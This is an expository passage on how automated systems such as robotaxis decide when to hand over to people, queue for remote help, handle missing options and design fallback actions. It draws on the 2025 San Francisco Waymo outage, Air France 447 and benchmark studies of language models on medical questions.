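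Chow's rule also depends on calibrated probabilities, because an overconfident program will answer when it should abstain. This applies both to an automated car and to a language model reading an incomplete medical case. Testers have to penalise needless abstentions as well as wrong answers, because otherwise a program could avoid every penalty by always abstaining.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining, regardless of who receives the case. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, in which the program accounts for how well the person receiving the case is likely to decide. The program should hand over a case when the expected loss from the person's decision, plus the loss from the delay, is lower than the expected loss from its own decision.

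The table compares this with Chow's rule at a 90% cutoff, when mistakes by the program and the operator are equally serious. It leaves out delay.

| Situation | Program is right | Operator is right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Clear, empty road | 99% | 97% | Keep | Keep |
| Temporary road signs | 92% | 99% | Keep | Hand over |
| Police officer directing traffic | 60% | 95% | Hand over | Hand over |
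| Dense fog, seen through the same camera | 70% | 65% | Hand over | Keep |

The program's confidence is high enough at the temporary signs for it to act under Chow's rule, but the operator would do better. In the fog, the program's confidence is low and the operator is even less reliable, so neither should choose a route and the car should probably stop.

To train such a program, developers need past cases that record both the correct answer and a person's decision. They train one component to make the decision and another to choose whether the program or a person should make it, and they adjust both to reduce the combined loss from the program's and the person's decisions. Training can then focus the program on cases that people find hard.

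The model of the operator can be wrong in the same ways as a sensor model. Developers usually collect human decisions in calm conditions, but an operator with fifty requests waiting may hurry and make more mistakes. Operators also differ from one another and get tired. Once the program is in use, people see only the cases it hands over, so developers stop learning how well people would have done on the rest.

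Many robotaxi companies use remote staff to answer questions from vehicles rather than to take over the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents respond to specific requests from a vehicle, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. The system requests information without handing over the decision, so it needs some way to judge whether the advice is sound.

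All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing a federal finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated about the opposite mistake, that cars might get stuck because they reject everything an operator recommends.

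### How help runs out

Suppose a fleet's operators can clear 10 requests a minute and a storm raises the number arriving to 20 a minute. The backlog then grows by 10 requests a minute, so a car that asks *t* minutes into the surge joins a queue of about 10*t* requests and waits about *t* minutes. For a car that faces a 2.6% chance of deep water, asking is no longer worthwhile after about 19.5 minutes, when 195 requests are waiting.

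The queue also outlasts the storm. If the surge lasts an hour and requests then fall to 5 a minute, the operators still have a backlog of 600, which shrinks by only 5 a minute and takes another two hours to clear.

Waits can become long before requests exceed capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, requests arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time, averaging 10 a minute. The average time to an answer, in minutes, is 1 / (10 − requests per minute). At 5 requests a minute this is 12 seconds, at 9 it is a minute, and at 9.9 it is ten minutes. A company that staffs its centre to match average demand has almost no spare capacity for a busy hour.

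If each car decides for itself whether to ask, the queue can eliminate the whole benefit of having operators. Cars will keep joining until the wait reaches 19.5 minutes, when each car loses as much by waiting as it gains from the answer. If a dispatcher accepted only 10 requests a minute from the start and had the other cars stop at once, the accepted cars would get answers almost immediately. Each would gain about 19.5, or 195 in total for every minute of the surge.

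The dispatcher should accept the requests where an answer would help most. A car gains 19.5 from a perfect answer in fog but only 2.6 in clear air. A car blocking others should also move up the queue, because answering its request frees them too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images of San Francisco and suggested that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular vehicles first. That is hard for a company that treats each vehicle as independent.

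Companies can rely on a small number of operators because cars usually need help at different times. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. Outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity this leaves, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need assistance.

Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes on average, independently of one another. The operators would receive about 5 requests a minute, and would get 20 or more in a single minute only once in several years. If a blackout makes every car ask once every 25 minutes, they would receive about 20 a minute for as long as it lasts. A disaster affects many cars at once, so designers should expect requests to surge. The same event may also cut communication links, keep staff from reaching work and raise unfamiliar questions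 that take longer to answer.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

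Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a 30 January filing to California's utilities regulator. It detected dark signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

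The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. Waymo has not published how many cars were waiting for an agent, or for how long, so nobody outside the company can reconstruct the queue.

The city's experience was worse than the 96% figure suggests. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Workers had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. The authority also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of vehicles.

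City officials had trouble reaching the company as well. The city's emergency director testified at a hearing on 2 March, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, that they called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. She also said that problems with the cars began almost as soon as the power failed, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account that the afternoon went smoothly.

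Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

Within minutes, a manager can see that requests are arriving faster than agents can clear them, long before the wait becomes intolerable. Waymo took almost an hour from the start of the surge to suspend service, and by then the mayor had texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At the March hearing, Waymo defended its decision not to cancel trips at once by saying that its protocol is to get passengers safely to their destinations.

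But Koopman separates management from software too sharply. Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for confirmation, apparently no matter how long the queue was. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and by its own account it had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

It is less clear whether the cars also lost their connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and experts suspected at the time that this had cut the cars off. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that it did. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections. The cause matters because extra agents would shorten a queue but could not help a car with no signal.

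The distance between the cars and the agents was probably a minor factor in the delays, though Markey's office criticises it because some agents work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at about 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States, both far shorter than a two-minute stop.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo product director told Wang (2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*) that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask at dark lights. This is the right kind of change, because cars should ask less often as the wait for an answer grows. Whether it is safe depends on how often the agents had stopped a car from crossing at the wrong moment, and Waymo's account of the outage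 doesn't include that figure.

The change also applies only to blackouts. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, a line of other robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and the traffic lights were not the problem this time.

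Experts disagree about whether robotaxis need more human help or less. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human interference would make them safer. Backup staff can help only while the connection works, so a car also needs a safe action it can take alone. But Riggs's approach leaves a car without help when it misunderstands a situation.

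California's legislature has sided mostly with Cummings. A law signed in September 2026 sets standards for remote operations and requires companies to notify local governments of systemwide failures, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Most of the law does not take effect until July 2028.

### Air France 447

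Waymo's cars kept control of the decision but waited too long for an answer. On 1 June 2009, the automation on an Air France Airbus A330 instead immediately handed control to pilots who were not ready for it.

The aircraft was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The flight computers detected that their airspeed readings disagreed and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control. They also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

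The degradation detector had worked. An autopilot that kept following false airspeeds could have been dangerous. In the two later 737 MAX crashes, automation acted on false readings from a different sensor. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The aircraft could still fly, and it would probably have continued safely until the probes cleared if the pilots had held its normal cruising attitude and thrust.

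French investigators found that nothing in the cockpit clearly showed the crew that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The pilots knew the autopilot was off, but they had to work out why from a series of messages about the effects of the conflict. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The stall warning then added to the confusion. Its designers had made it stop when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the angle readings as invalid at such low speeds. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed rose and the warning started again. A pilot who took the silence as a sign of recovery would have been wrong, and a car that takes a silent water alarm as a sign of a dry road would make the same mistake.

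### What a usable handover needs

A handover can work only if the person has enough time to notice the request, understand the situation and act. Suppose a car travelling at 24 m/s alerts its driver 300 metres before a flood. The car needs 48 metres to brake, which leaves the driver 252 metres, or 10.5 seconds, to respond. A driver who needs 3 seconds to look up, 5 to understand the situation and 1 to act can stop in time. If the alert comes at 200 metres, the same driver has only 6.3 seconds to respond and cannot stop before the water.

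The car can gain time by slowing down before it hands over. Braking at 3 m/s² from 24 to 12 m/s uses 72 of the 200 metres. The car then travels 108 metres during the driver's nine seconds and 12 metres during the final braking, for a total of 192. For a remote operator, the designer also has to add the time spent in the queue, which can be far longer than all the other steps together.

Some people will still not respond in time, so the outcome depends on what the car does by default. Suppose the probability of deep water is 20% and a person gives the right answer in time in 90% of cases. If the car stops when nobody answers, the expected loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6, before counting the wait. If it carries on, the expected loss is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 200 = 23.6, which is worse than the loss of 20 from stopping without asking anyone.

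A request to a person should include the input that has failed, the system's confidence in the other inputs, its intended action and the deadline for an answer. The Air France crew would have learned far more from a message such as "airspeed unreliable, hold attitude and thrust" than they did from the loss of the autopilot. The designer should put these details first and leave out minor warnings, which take time to read.

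Finally, the recipient has to be able to take over, which requires practice, attention and working controls. People lose skills when automation does the work for them, so employers have to schedule practice in the specific failures that will lead to a handover. Koopman similarly proposed that robotaxi companies hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

In San Francisco, handovers went by default to police and firefighters, who had other emergencies to deal with. Even trained crews can't move a car whose controls don't respond. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed during the July gridlock.

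A system can check some of this before it hands over control. It can require the person to confirm that they have taken over, and keep steering, braking or holding the aircraft level until they do. This works only while the system still has enough reliable information to do those things safely.

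## Deciding when the best option may not be on the list

An operator's answer helps a car choose between the actions it already has, which on the flooded road have mostly been proceeding and stopping. Suppose the car can also creep to the edge of the water while a probe on its bumper measures the depth, then drive through or back away. The losses in this example are again invented.

| Action | Loss if shallow | Loss if deep | Expected loss at 0.27% | Expected loss at 2.6% |
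|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 0 | 1000 | 2.7 | 26.2 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Creep and probe | 3 | 8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Creeping has a lower loss than stopping whether or not the water is deep, so stopping is never the best choice. Every rule that favoured stopping led to the better of two poor options. The rules that favoured proceeding did little better, since at the best estimate of a 1.4% probability of deep water, proceeding has an expected loss of 14.4, compared with about 3.1 for creeping. Proceeding is still best when that probability is below 0.30%, as it is after a silent alarm in clear air.

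No decision rule can make up for missing actions by comparing the ones listed. A short list can even make a poor choice look good, as the example of reversing showed for regret. Adding creeping to the list raises the worst regret of proceeding over the range of probabilities from 6.2 to 23.0.

A better list of options also reduces the need for an operator's help. In fog, a perfect answer from an operator is worth 19.5 to a car that can only proceed or stop, but only 2.9 to one that can also creep. The car that can creep should therefore join the operators' queue only if it expects a reply within about three minutes.

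The figures for creeping assume that the probe works. If it misses deep water, the car drives in and loses 1000. When the water is deep, creeping no longer beats stopping once the probe's miss rate exceeds about 1.2%. At a 2.6% probability of deep water, however, creeping has the lower expected loss until the miss rate reaches about 65%.

### Learning that more actions exist

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to a decision maker that starts out aware of only some of the available actions and knows that others may exist. In every state it can play a special *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal another action. The decision maker must then try that action to learn what it does. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, which uses up time.

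The model includes a discovery probability, *D*(*j*, *t*), which is the chance that attempt *t* finds a new action when *j* actions remain to be found and all earlier attempts in that state have failed. This probability rises with *t* when someone looks for the power button on a phone, because each failure rules out a place. It stays constant when a program tests possible actions at random, and it falls when a mathematician looks for a proof and begins to doubt that one exists.

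The decision maker can learn to act almost as well as possible if the sum *D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum levels off at a finite value, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and a missing action would improve the result, then no method can guarantee that the decision maker will learn to do so. The table shows three possible searches for one missing action.

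| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Still missing after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 / (*t* + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 / (*t* + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

The third search starts with a 25% chance of success, compared with 1% for the first. But that chance falls so fast that the search has about a 50% chance of never finding the action. Halpern and colleagues show that this is true even if the decision maker knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

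The search also needs a stopping point. Their algorithm explores a state until the sum reaches ln(4*N* / δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With one state, a δ of 5% and a 1% chance per attempt, that takes 439 attempts.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of the discovery probability. If a designer believes a search follows the second row of the table when it really follows the third, the program will stop after 121 attempts. The designer will then put the chance of having missed the action at under 1%, when it is slightly over 50%.

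Even a search that is bound to succeed may take too long. A robot with 20 joints, each with three possible settings, has about 3.5 billion combinations. If only one is useful, each random test has the same small chance of finding it. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the search will eventually succeed, but at ten tests a second it would take 11 years on average. Halpern and colleagues conclude that engineers must design the actions themselves when automatic discovery would be too slow.

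### When trying an action can wreck the car

In this model, looking for an action only takes time, but trying one can be fatal. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), which applies the model to continuous movement, notes that most actions available to a humanoid robot make it lose control and fall. The robot can often recover from a fall, unlike a car that has driven into deep water.

The learning algorithm makes this problem worse. It initially assigns every untried action the highest possible reward, so it tries them all. It then repeats each one until it has a good estimate of the results. For one state, one step and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum reward, the formula in the proof gives 64,001 trials of each action. Practical learning may need far fewer, but driving into deep water even once is unacceptable.

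The guarantee of near-optimal behaviour is also useless when a mistake is permanent. It compares the learned plan with the best average reward that any plan can achieve from its worst starting state. If one possible state is a wrecked car that earns no further reward, that benchmark is zero and every plan meets it.

A designer therefore has to account directly for the harm a failed trial could do. Suppose nobody has tested creeping, and the designers think there is a 5% chance that it fails completely and wrecks the car. That risk adds an expected loss of 50 to the first trial. If creeping works, it reduces the expected loss by about 17 at each later dip in fog, so the trial is worthwhile only if at least four such dips lie ahead. A fleet that shares trial results will easily meet that condition, but the passengers in the trial car bear all the risk while others get most of the benefit.

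Trials on a closed track avoid this, because a failure there destroys a car but kills no one. They also provide the numbers the designers need. To show with 95% confidence that the probe misses less than 1.2% of deep water, the designers would need about 250 independent trials in deep water without a miss. Once a car is on the road, it can safely search for new actions by calculation or simulation, but it should carry out only those whose worst effects already have a known limit.

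### How economists model unawareness

In research on unawareness, economists have mostly studied people who are unaware of possible events. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, found that this research had largely left out unknown actions and consequences.

Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero, because nobody can assign a probability to something they have not thought of. Bayes' rule cannot help in either case, because it can never raise a probability from zero or add a possibility to the list.

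In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) offer a rule for what to do when the list grows. They define a state as a full statement of which consequence each available act would have. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. If someone instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

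Their rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. The car begins with a 5% probability of deep water and 95% of shallow, a ratio of 1 to 19. If its designers learn that a flood can wash away the road and drop a car into the hole, and give this a probability of 10%, the old probabilities shrink in proportion, to 4.5% and 85.5%. If the designers instead discover the option of creeping, deep water keeps its 5%, now split between cases where creeping works and cases where it fails.

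This is sensible, since adding a manoeuvre does not change the depth of the water. But the theory does not specify the 10% or how to split the 5%, and whether the new action is safe depends on these figures. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply the starting probabilities either.

Other researchers dispute the rule. Suppose the designers learn that a reservoir upstream sometimes releases water at night. The release is a new possibility, but it also makes deep water more likely relative to shallow, so the ratio of 1 to 19 should change. A defender of the rule could answer that it covers only new possibilities, and the designers have also learned a fact. In practice, people often learn both together. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) note that disclosure can inform people and expand their awareness at once, and they propose a model that does not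 require fixed ratios.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson ask how far the Bayesian habit of changing as little as possible should extend to new ideas. In a summary of their work, Stefánsson calls the fixed-ratio principle "not generally fitting" and defends a narrower version. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples that Anna Mahtani published in 2021. He argues that people must settle how a new possibility changes their picture of the old ones before they assign probabilities. For the car, this means revising the list of states before reusing any number from the old one.

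In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even slight doubts about their starting probabilities may appear to break the rule, because the discovery can lead them to replace those probabilities with another set.

### Knowing that something is missing

A designer can know that a list is incomplete without knowing what it lacks. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. In the extended theory, these people hold beliefs about how likely a discovery is and assign a value to consequences that may not exist.

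A simpler device is a *catch-all*, an extra possibility that means "something we have not thought of". Suppose the designers give it a probability of 2% in clear air. If they assume that every action would then do equally badly, the catch-all does not change which action is best. If they assume that proceeding would lose 1000 and stopping would still lose only 20, the expected loss of proceeding rises from 2.7 to 22.6, and stopping becomes the better of the original two actions. The decision then depends on a loss that nobody can estimate, because the event is unspecified.

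Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective and conclude that standard Bayesian theory needs amending. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this objection fails. On her view, becoming aware of a possibility means learning to draw finer distinctions, which the standard theory can accommodate. Even if she is right, a catch-all is more useful for states than for actions, because a car can assign a probability to "some other hazard" but cannot carry out an unspecified manoeuvre.

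Past experience can show how incomplete a list is likely to be. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that people seem to learn which situations tend to hold surprises. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next case will be of a new kind as the share of past cases whose kind has appeared only once. If operators have freed stuck cars 2,000 times, and 30 of those rescues each used a manoeuvre that appears nowhere else in the log, the next rescue has about a 1.5% chance of needing a manoeuvre that is not in the log. The estimate assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so a company should calculate it separately for floods, fires and ordinary traffic.

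### Finding options in practice

Designers can do much of the search for options before the car leaves the factory. They should list the options before anyone scores them, because a table of losses draws attention to the rows already in it. Several people can write lists separately, so that the first suggestion does not steer the rest. Designers are likely to find actions that programmers would miss if they ask rescue crews and drivers who cross fords, and read the operators' logs. Ruling out the obvious choices also helps, because an engineer who has to say what the car should do if it could neither proceed nor stop will soon think of reversing or probing.

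A program can build further options by combining simple ones. Suppose the car has four speeds, three directions, three ways of sensing the road and two ways of contacting people. That gives 72 combinations, including creeping while probing. There are then 5,184 two-step plans and 373,248 three-step plans. The program needs quick checks to discard plans that are impossible, illegal or plainly dangerous. Engineers should sample the discarded plans, because a check that is too strict can remove the best one.

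No list will cover everything, so a system should also protect the choices it may need later. The economist David Kreps modelled people who first choose a menu and later choose an action from it. Svetlova and van Elst explain that in such models, people who are less aware of what may happen prefer more flexible menus. A car that pauses at the last junction before a dip can still reverse out at a loss of 5, while one that drives to the water's edge may find a van behind it and have to stop at a loss of 20. If pausing adds a loss of 2, it is worthwhile when there is more than about a 13% chance that the car will need to reverse out and would have been blocked if it hadn't paused.

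While the car is running, the action set should include "none of these". Like any other action, it needs a loss and a procedure, or the program will never choose it or will choose it and then do nothing. The procedure might be to hold still and search for a new plan for one minute, at a loss of 1. If the search has a 30% chance of finding an option like creeping, it lowers the expected loss in fog by about 5, so it is worth the minute. In clear air, proceeding has an expected loss of only 2.7, so the same search would add more loss than it could remove.

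When all the listed options are poor, that is therefore a reason to search for another. Designers can identify such situations in advance by plotting the lowest expected loss among the listed options against the probability of deep water. If the only options are proceeding and stopping, that loss rises to 20 at a probability of 2% and stays there at all higher probabilities. A new action would help most in this long flat range. Looking only at the best action for each known state would reveal less, because much of creeping's advantage comes from doing fairly well in both states.

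Sometimes no good option exists, and searching for one only delays the least bad action. The search needs a time limit, and the car needs somewhere safe to wait while it searches.

### Tests that remove the right answer

One way to test whether a program notices a missing option is to delete the correct one. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text, in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". In the published example, the deleted answer is "Reassurance". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, prompted to reason step by step.

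| Model | Correct on the original questions | Correct after the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

The other three models also did worse on the altered questions. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers had trained to reason at length. When the right answer was absent, the models often chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis from the list, which is the failure that matters for a system with only a few actions to choose from. Bedi and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about newer models.

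They interpret the drop as evidence that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That is one explanation, but the change also makes the questions harder. A student can answer the original by recognising one good option, but has to reject all the others to answer the altered version. Models may also have learned from exam papers that "none" is rarely correct.

The test can't separate good judgement from a habit of rejecting the list, because "None of the other answers" was correct in every altered question. A program that chose it whenever it appeared would have scored 100%. To tell the two apart, testers would have to add the same option to questions that still contain the right answer. Choosing "none" also doesn't show that a model can work out what to do instead. In practice, it would need to tell a doctor that the patient requires only reassurance, or decide that a car should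 move very slowly.

### Tests that remove the list

Another approach is to drop the options and let the program answer in its own words. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 60 written cases in which a patient describes symptoms. The task was to decide how urgently the patient needed care, and the four options were to stay at home, see a doctor within a few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department. Both formats used the same description, but only the multiple-choice version ended with the options and an instruction to reply with one letter.

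| Model | Correct with four options | Correct in free text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

Removing the list helped the smallest model and hurt the larger Gemma. The difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. These are small, freely available models. Two other language models graded the free-text answers, so part of each difference may come from the grading. The results still show that a score on a fixed list can understate or overstate how well a model does without one.

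In 14 cases the smallest model was right in free text and wrong when choosing from the list. Each time, it chose a visit within a few weeks for a patient who needed one within two days. When the researchers tried every other assignment of the four answers to the letters, its average score rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text result. Most of its apparent failure therefore came from how the answers were originally assigned to letters. Changing the assignment made little difference to the other two models' scores.

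The researchers also used a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases based on the models' internal activity. While a model read the case, the classifier scored at least 0.95 in either format, where chance is 0.5. When the model was about to choose a letter, the score fell to 0.84 for the larger Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. This suggests that the formats diverge late, when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer. The evidence is not conclusive, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and altering the relevant activity in the smallest model changed at most 2 of its 60 answers.

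An earlier study by Fraile Navarro with Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera found a much larger effect in some leading commercial models. In an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they could write freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to pick a letter. A hospital therefore can't correct a multiple-choice score by adding or subtracting a standard amount. It has to test the model in the format that patients will use.

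Free text also allowed answers that were not among the four options. In four cases, the larger Gemma model made its advice depend on a missing fact, for example by recommending emergency care above one blood pressure and a routine appointment below another. A clinician judged three of these answers appropriate. The main scoring converted all four into single letters and marked them correct, so stating the condition did not affect the model's score.

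## Designing fallback actions

A car still has to do something when its sensors are unreliable and it can't find a good option. A *fallback action* is one that designers prepare for when conditions no longer justify normal operation. The examples again use invented numbers unless a source is named.

### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

A *fail-safe* system moves to a harmless state when a part fails, usually by stopping. A *fail-operational* system cannot reach a harmless state immediately, so it must keep working after the fault. For example, a lift can stop and hold its position between floors, but an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway.

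Some machines can stop safely only in certain situations or after running a little longer. An infusion pump can usually stop safely, but if the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, the pump has to keep running until a nurse replaces the pump. A car can stop, but it must still steer, brake and sense the road for the seconds it takes to reach a safe place.

As with redundant sensors, two computers are enough for a system that can shut down when they disagree, but a system that must keep working (a fail-operational system) needs a way to tell which is right or a simpler way to operate. Its backup also has to last longer. Suppose a backup computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If a car needs it for 30 seconds to reach the kerb, the chance of it failing on the way is about 1 in 1.2 million. For an airliner three hours from a runway, the chance is about 1 in 3,300.

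### Where it is safe to stop

The worked example set the loss for stopping at 20, assuming a place like a lay-by. Stopping elsewhere can be much worse, and the loss from stopping in the same place can change from one minute to the next.

| Where the car stops | Loss | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Kerb of a quiet street | 20 | Other traffic can pass |
| Fast lane in fog | 100 | A following vehicle may hit the car |
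| Tunnel | 150 | As above, and passengers have few ways out |
| Narrow street on a fire route | 20 | Little traffic uses the street |
| The same street during a fire | 300 | The car blocks the fire engine |

A car that develops a fault in a tunnel could stop at once or drive on to a kerb beyond the exit. If stopping in the tunnel has a loss of 150, stopping at the kerb a loss of 20, and a crash on the way a loss of 1000, driving on is better as long as the chance of a crash is below (150 − 20) / (1000 − 20), or about 13%. Most faults in tunnels carry a lower risk than this, so a car instructed to "stop immediately on any fault" would usually take the worse action there.

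A car that stops because its inputs are degraded or incomplete may have to use those same inputs to choose where to stop. In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, according to its passenger, a journalist, in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Designers can reduce this risk by marking stopping places on the map in advance and excluding low-lying ones during heavy rain.

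A stop that is harmless for one car can be dangerous when a whole fleet does it. In April 2026, a malfunction left more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo directed its cars to park where they would not obstruct emergency vehicles, which requires more capability than stopping in place.

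### A graded response

Most faults do not justify an immediate stop. A graded response first reduces speed or restricts movement somewhat, and goes further only if the problem continues or gets worse. The table shows one possible design for the car.

| Stage | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduce speed | Visibility is shorter than the distance the car needs to stop | Visibility exceeds that distance by a quarter for 30 seconds |
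| 2. Restrict manoeuvres, with no overtaking or turning across traffic | One type of sensor fails, or disagrees with the others for a second | All sensors pass their self-tests and agree for two minutes |
| 3. Use a simpler controller that only keeps the lane and brakes | The main program responds late or proposes an unsafe action | The main program has restarted and passed every check for five minutes |
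| 4. Reach a minimal risk condition | The car is about to leave its operational design domain, or the remaining sensors cannot support stage 3 | The cause is known and has gone, and the route ahead is usable |
| 5. Call for help | The car begins heading for a stop | A person confirms that the car can continue, or a crew removes it |

With the half-second response and 6 m/s² braking used earlier, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 metres to stop, so it should start slowing before visibility falls to 90 metres. If dirt then blocks a camera, the car stops overtaking because it can no longer check the next lane properly. If the main program starts responding late, the simpler controller takes over and holds the lane. If fog also makes the remaining sensors unusable, the car heads for a safe place to stop.

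The car should be able to skip stages. If it suddenly loses all its cameras, it should go straight to stage 4. It should also call for help while it is still moving, because operators may take minutes to reply.

Each stage of a fallback carries its own risk. Slowing to 10 m/s on a motorway may keep a car from hitting something ahead but cause another vehicle to hit it from behind. The designer should therefore give each stage a time limit or an escalation condition, so that the car doesn't remain in a dangerous intermediate stage.

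### Why leaving needs a stricter test

If a car uses the same threshold to enter and leave a fallback stage, ordinary noise will make it switch back and forth. A gap between the two thresholds, called *hysteresis*, makes this less frequent. Suppose a car slows when measured visibility falls below 60 metres, true visibility is exactly 60 metres, and each second's reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 metres. With a single threshold, the car would change stage every two seconds on average. If it had to measure 75 metres before speeding up again, only about one reading in 740 would be high enough by chance. Requiring several such readings in a row would make a mistaken return to speed even rarer.

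The earlier alert is also evidence about whether the camera is blind. The high-threshold detector described earlier catches 95% of blind camera minutes and gives false alarms in 0.1% of clear ones. On an ordinary drive, a "clear" result leaves a 0.005% chance that the camera is blind. Just after an alert, the same result leaves a 4.5% chance, about 900 times higher. The car may tolerate the same risk before and after an alert, but after one it needs much more evidence to get back below that level. Three clear results in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.01% if their errors were independent, but the extra results add little if the same glare misleads the detector each time.

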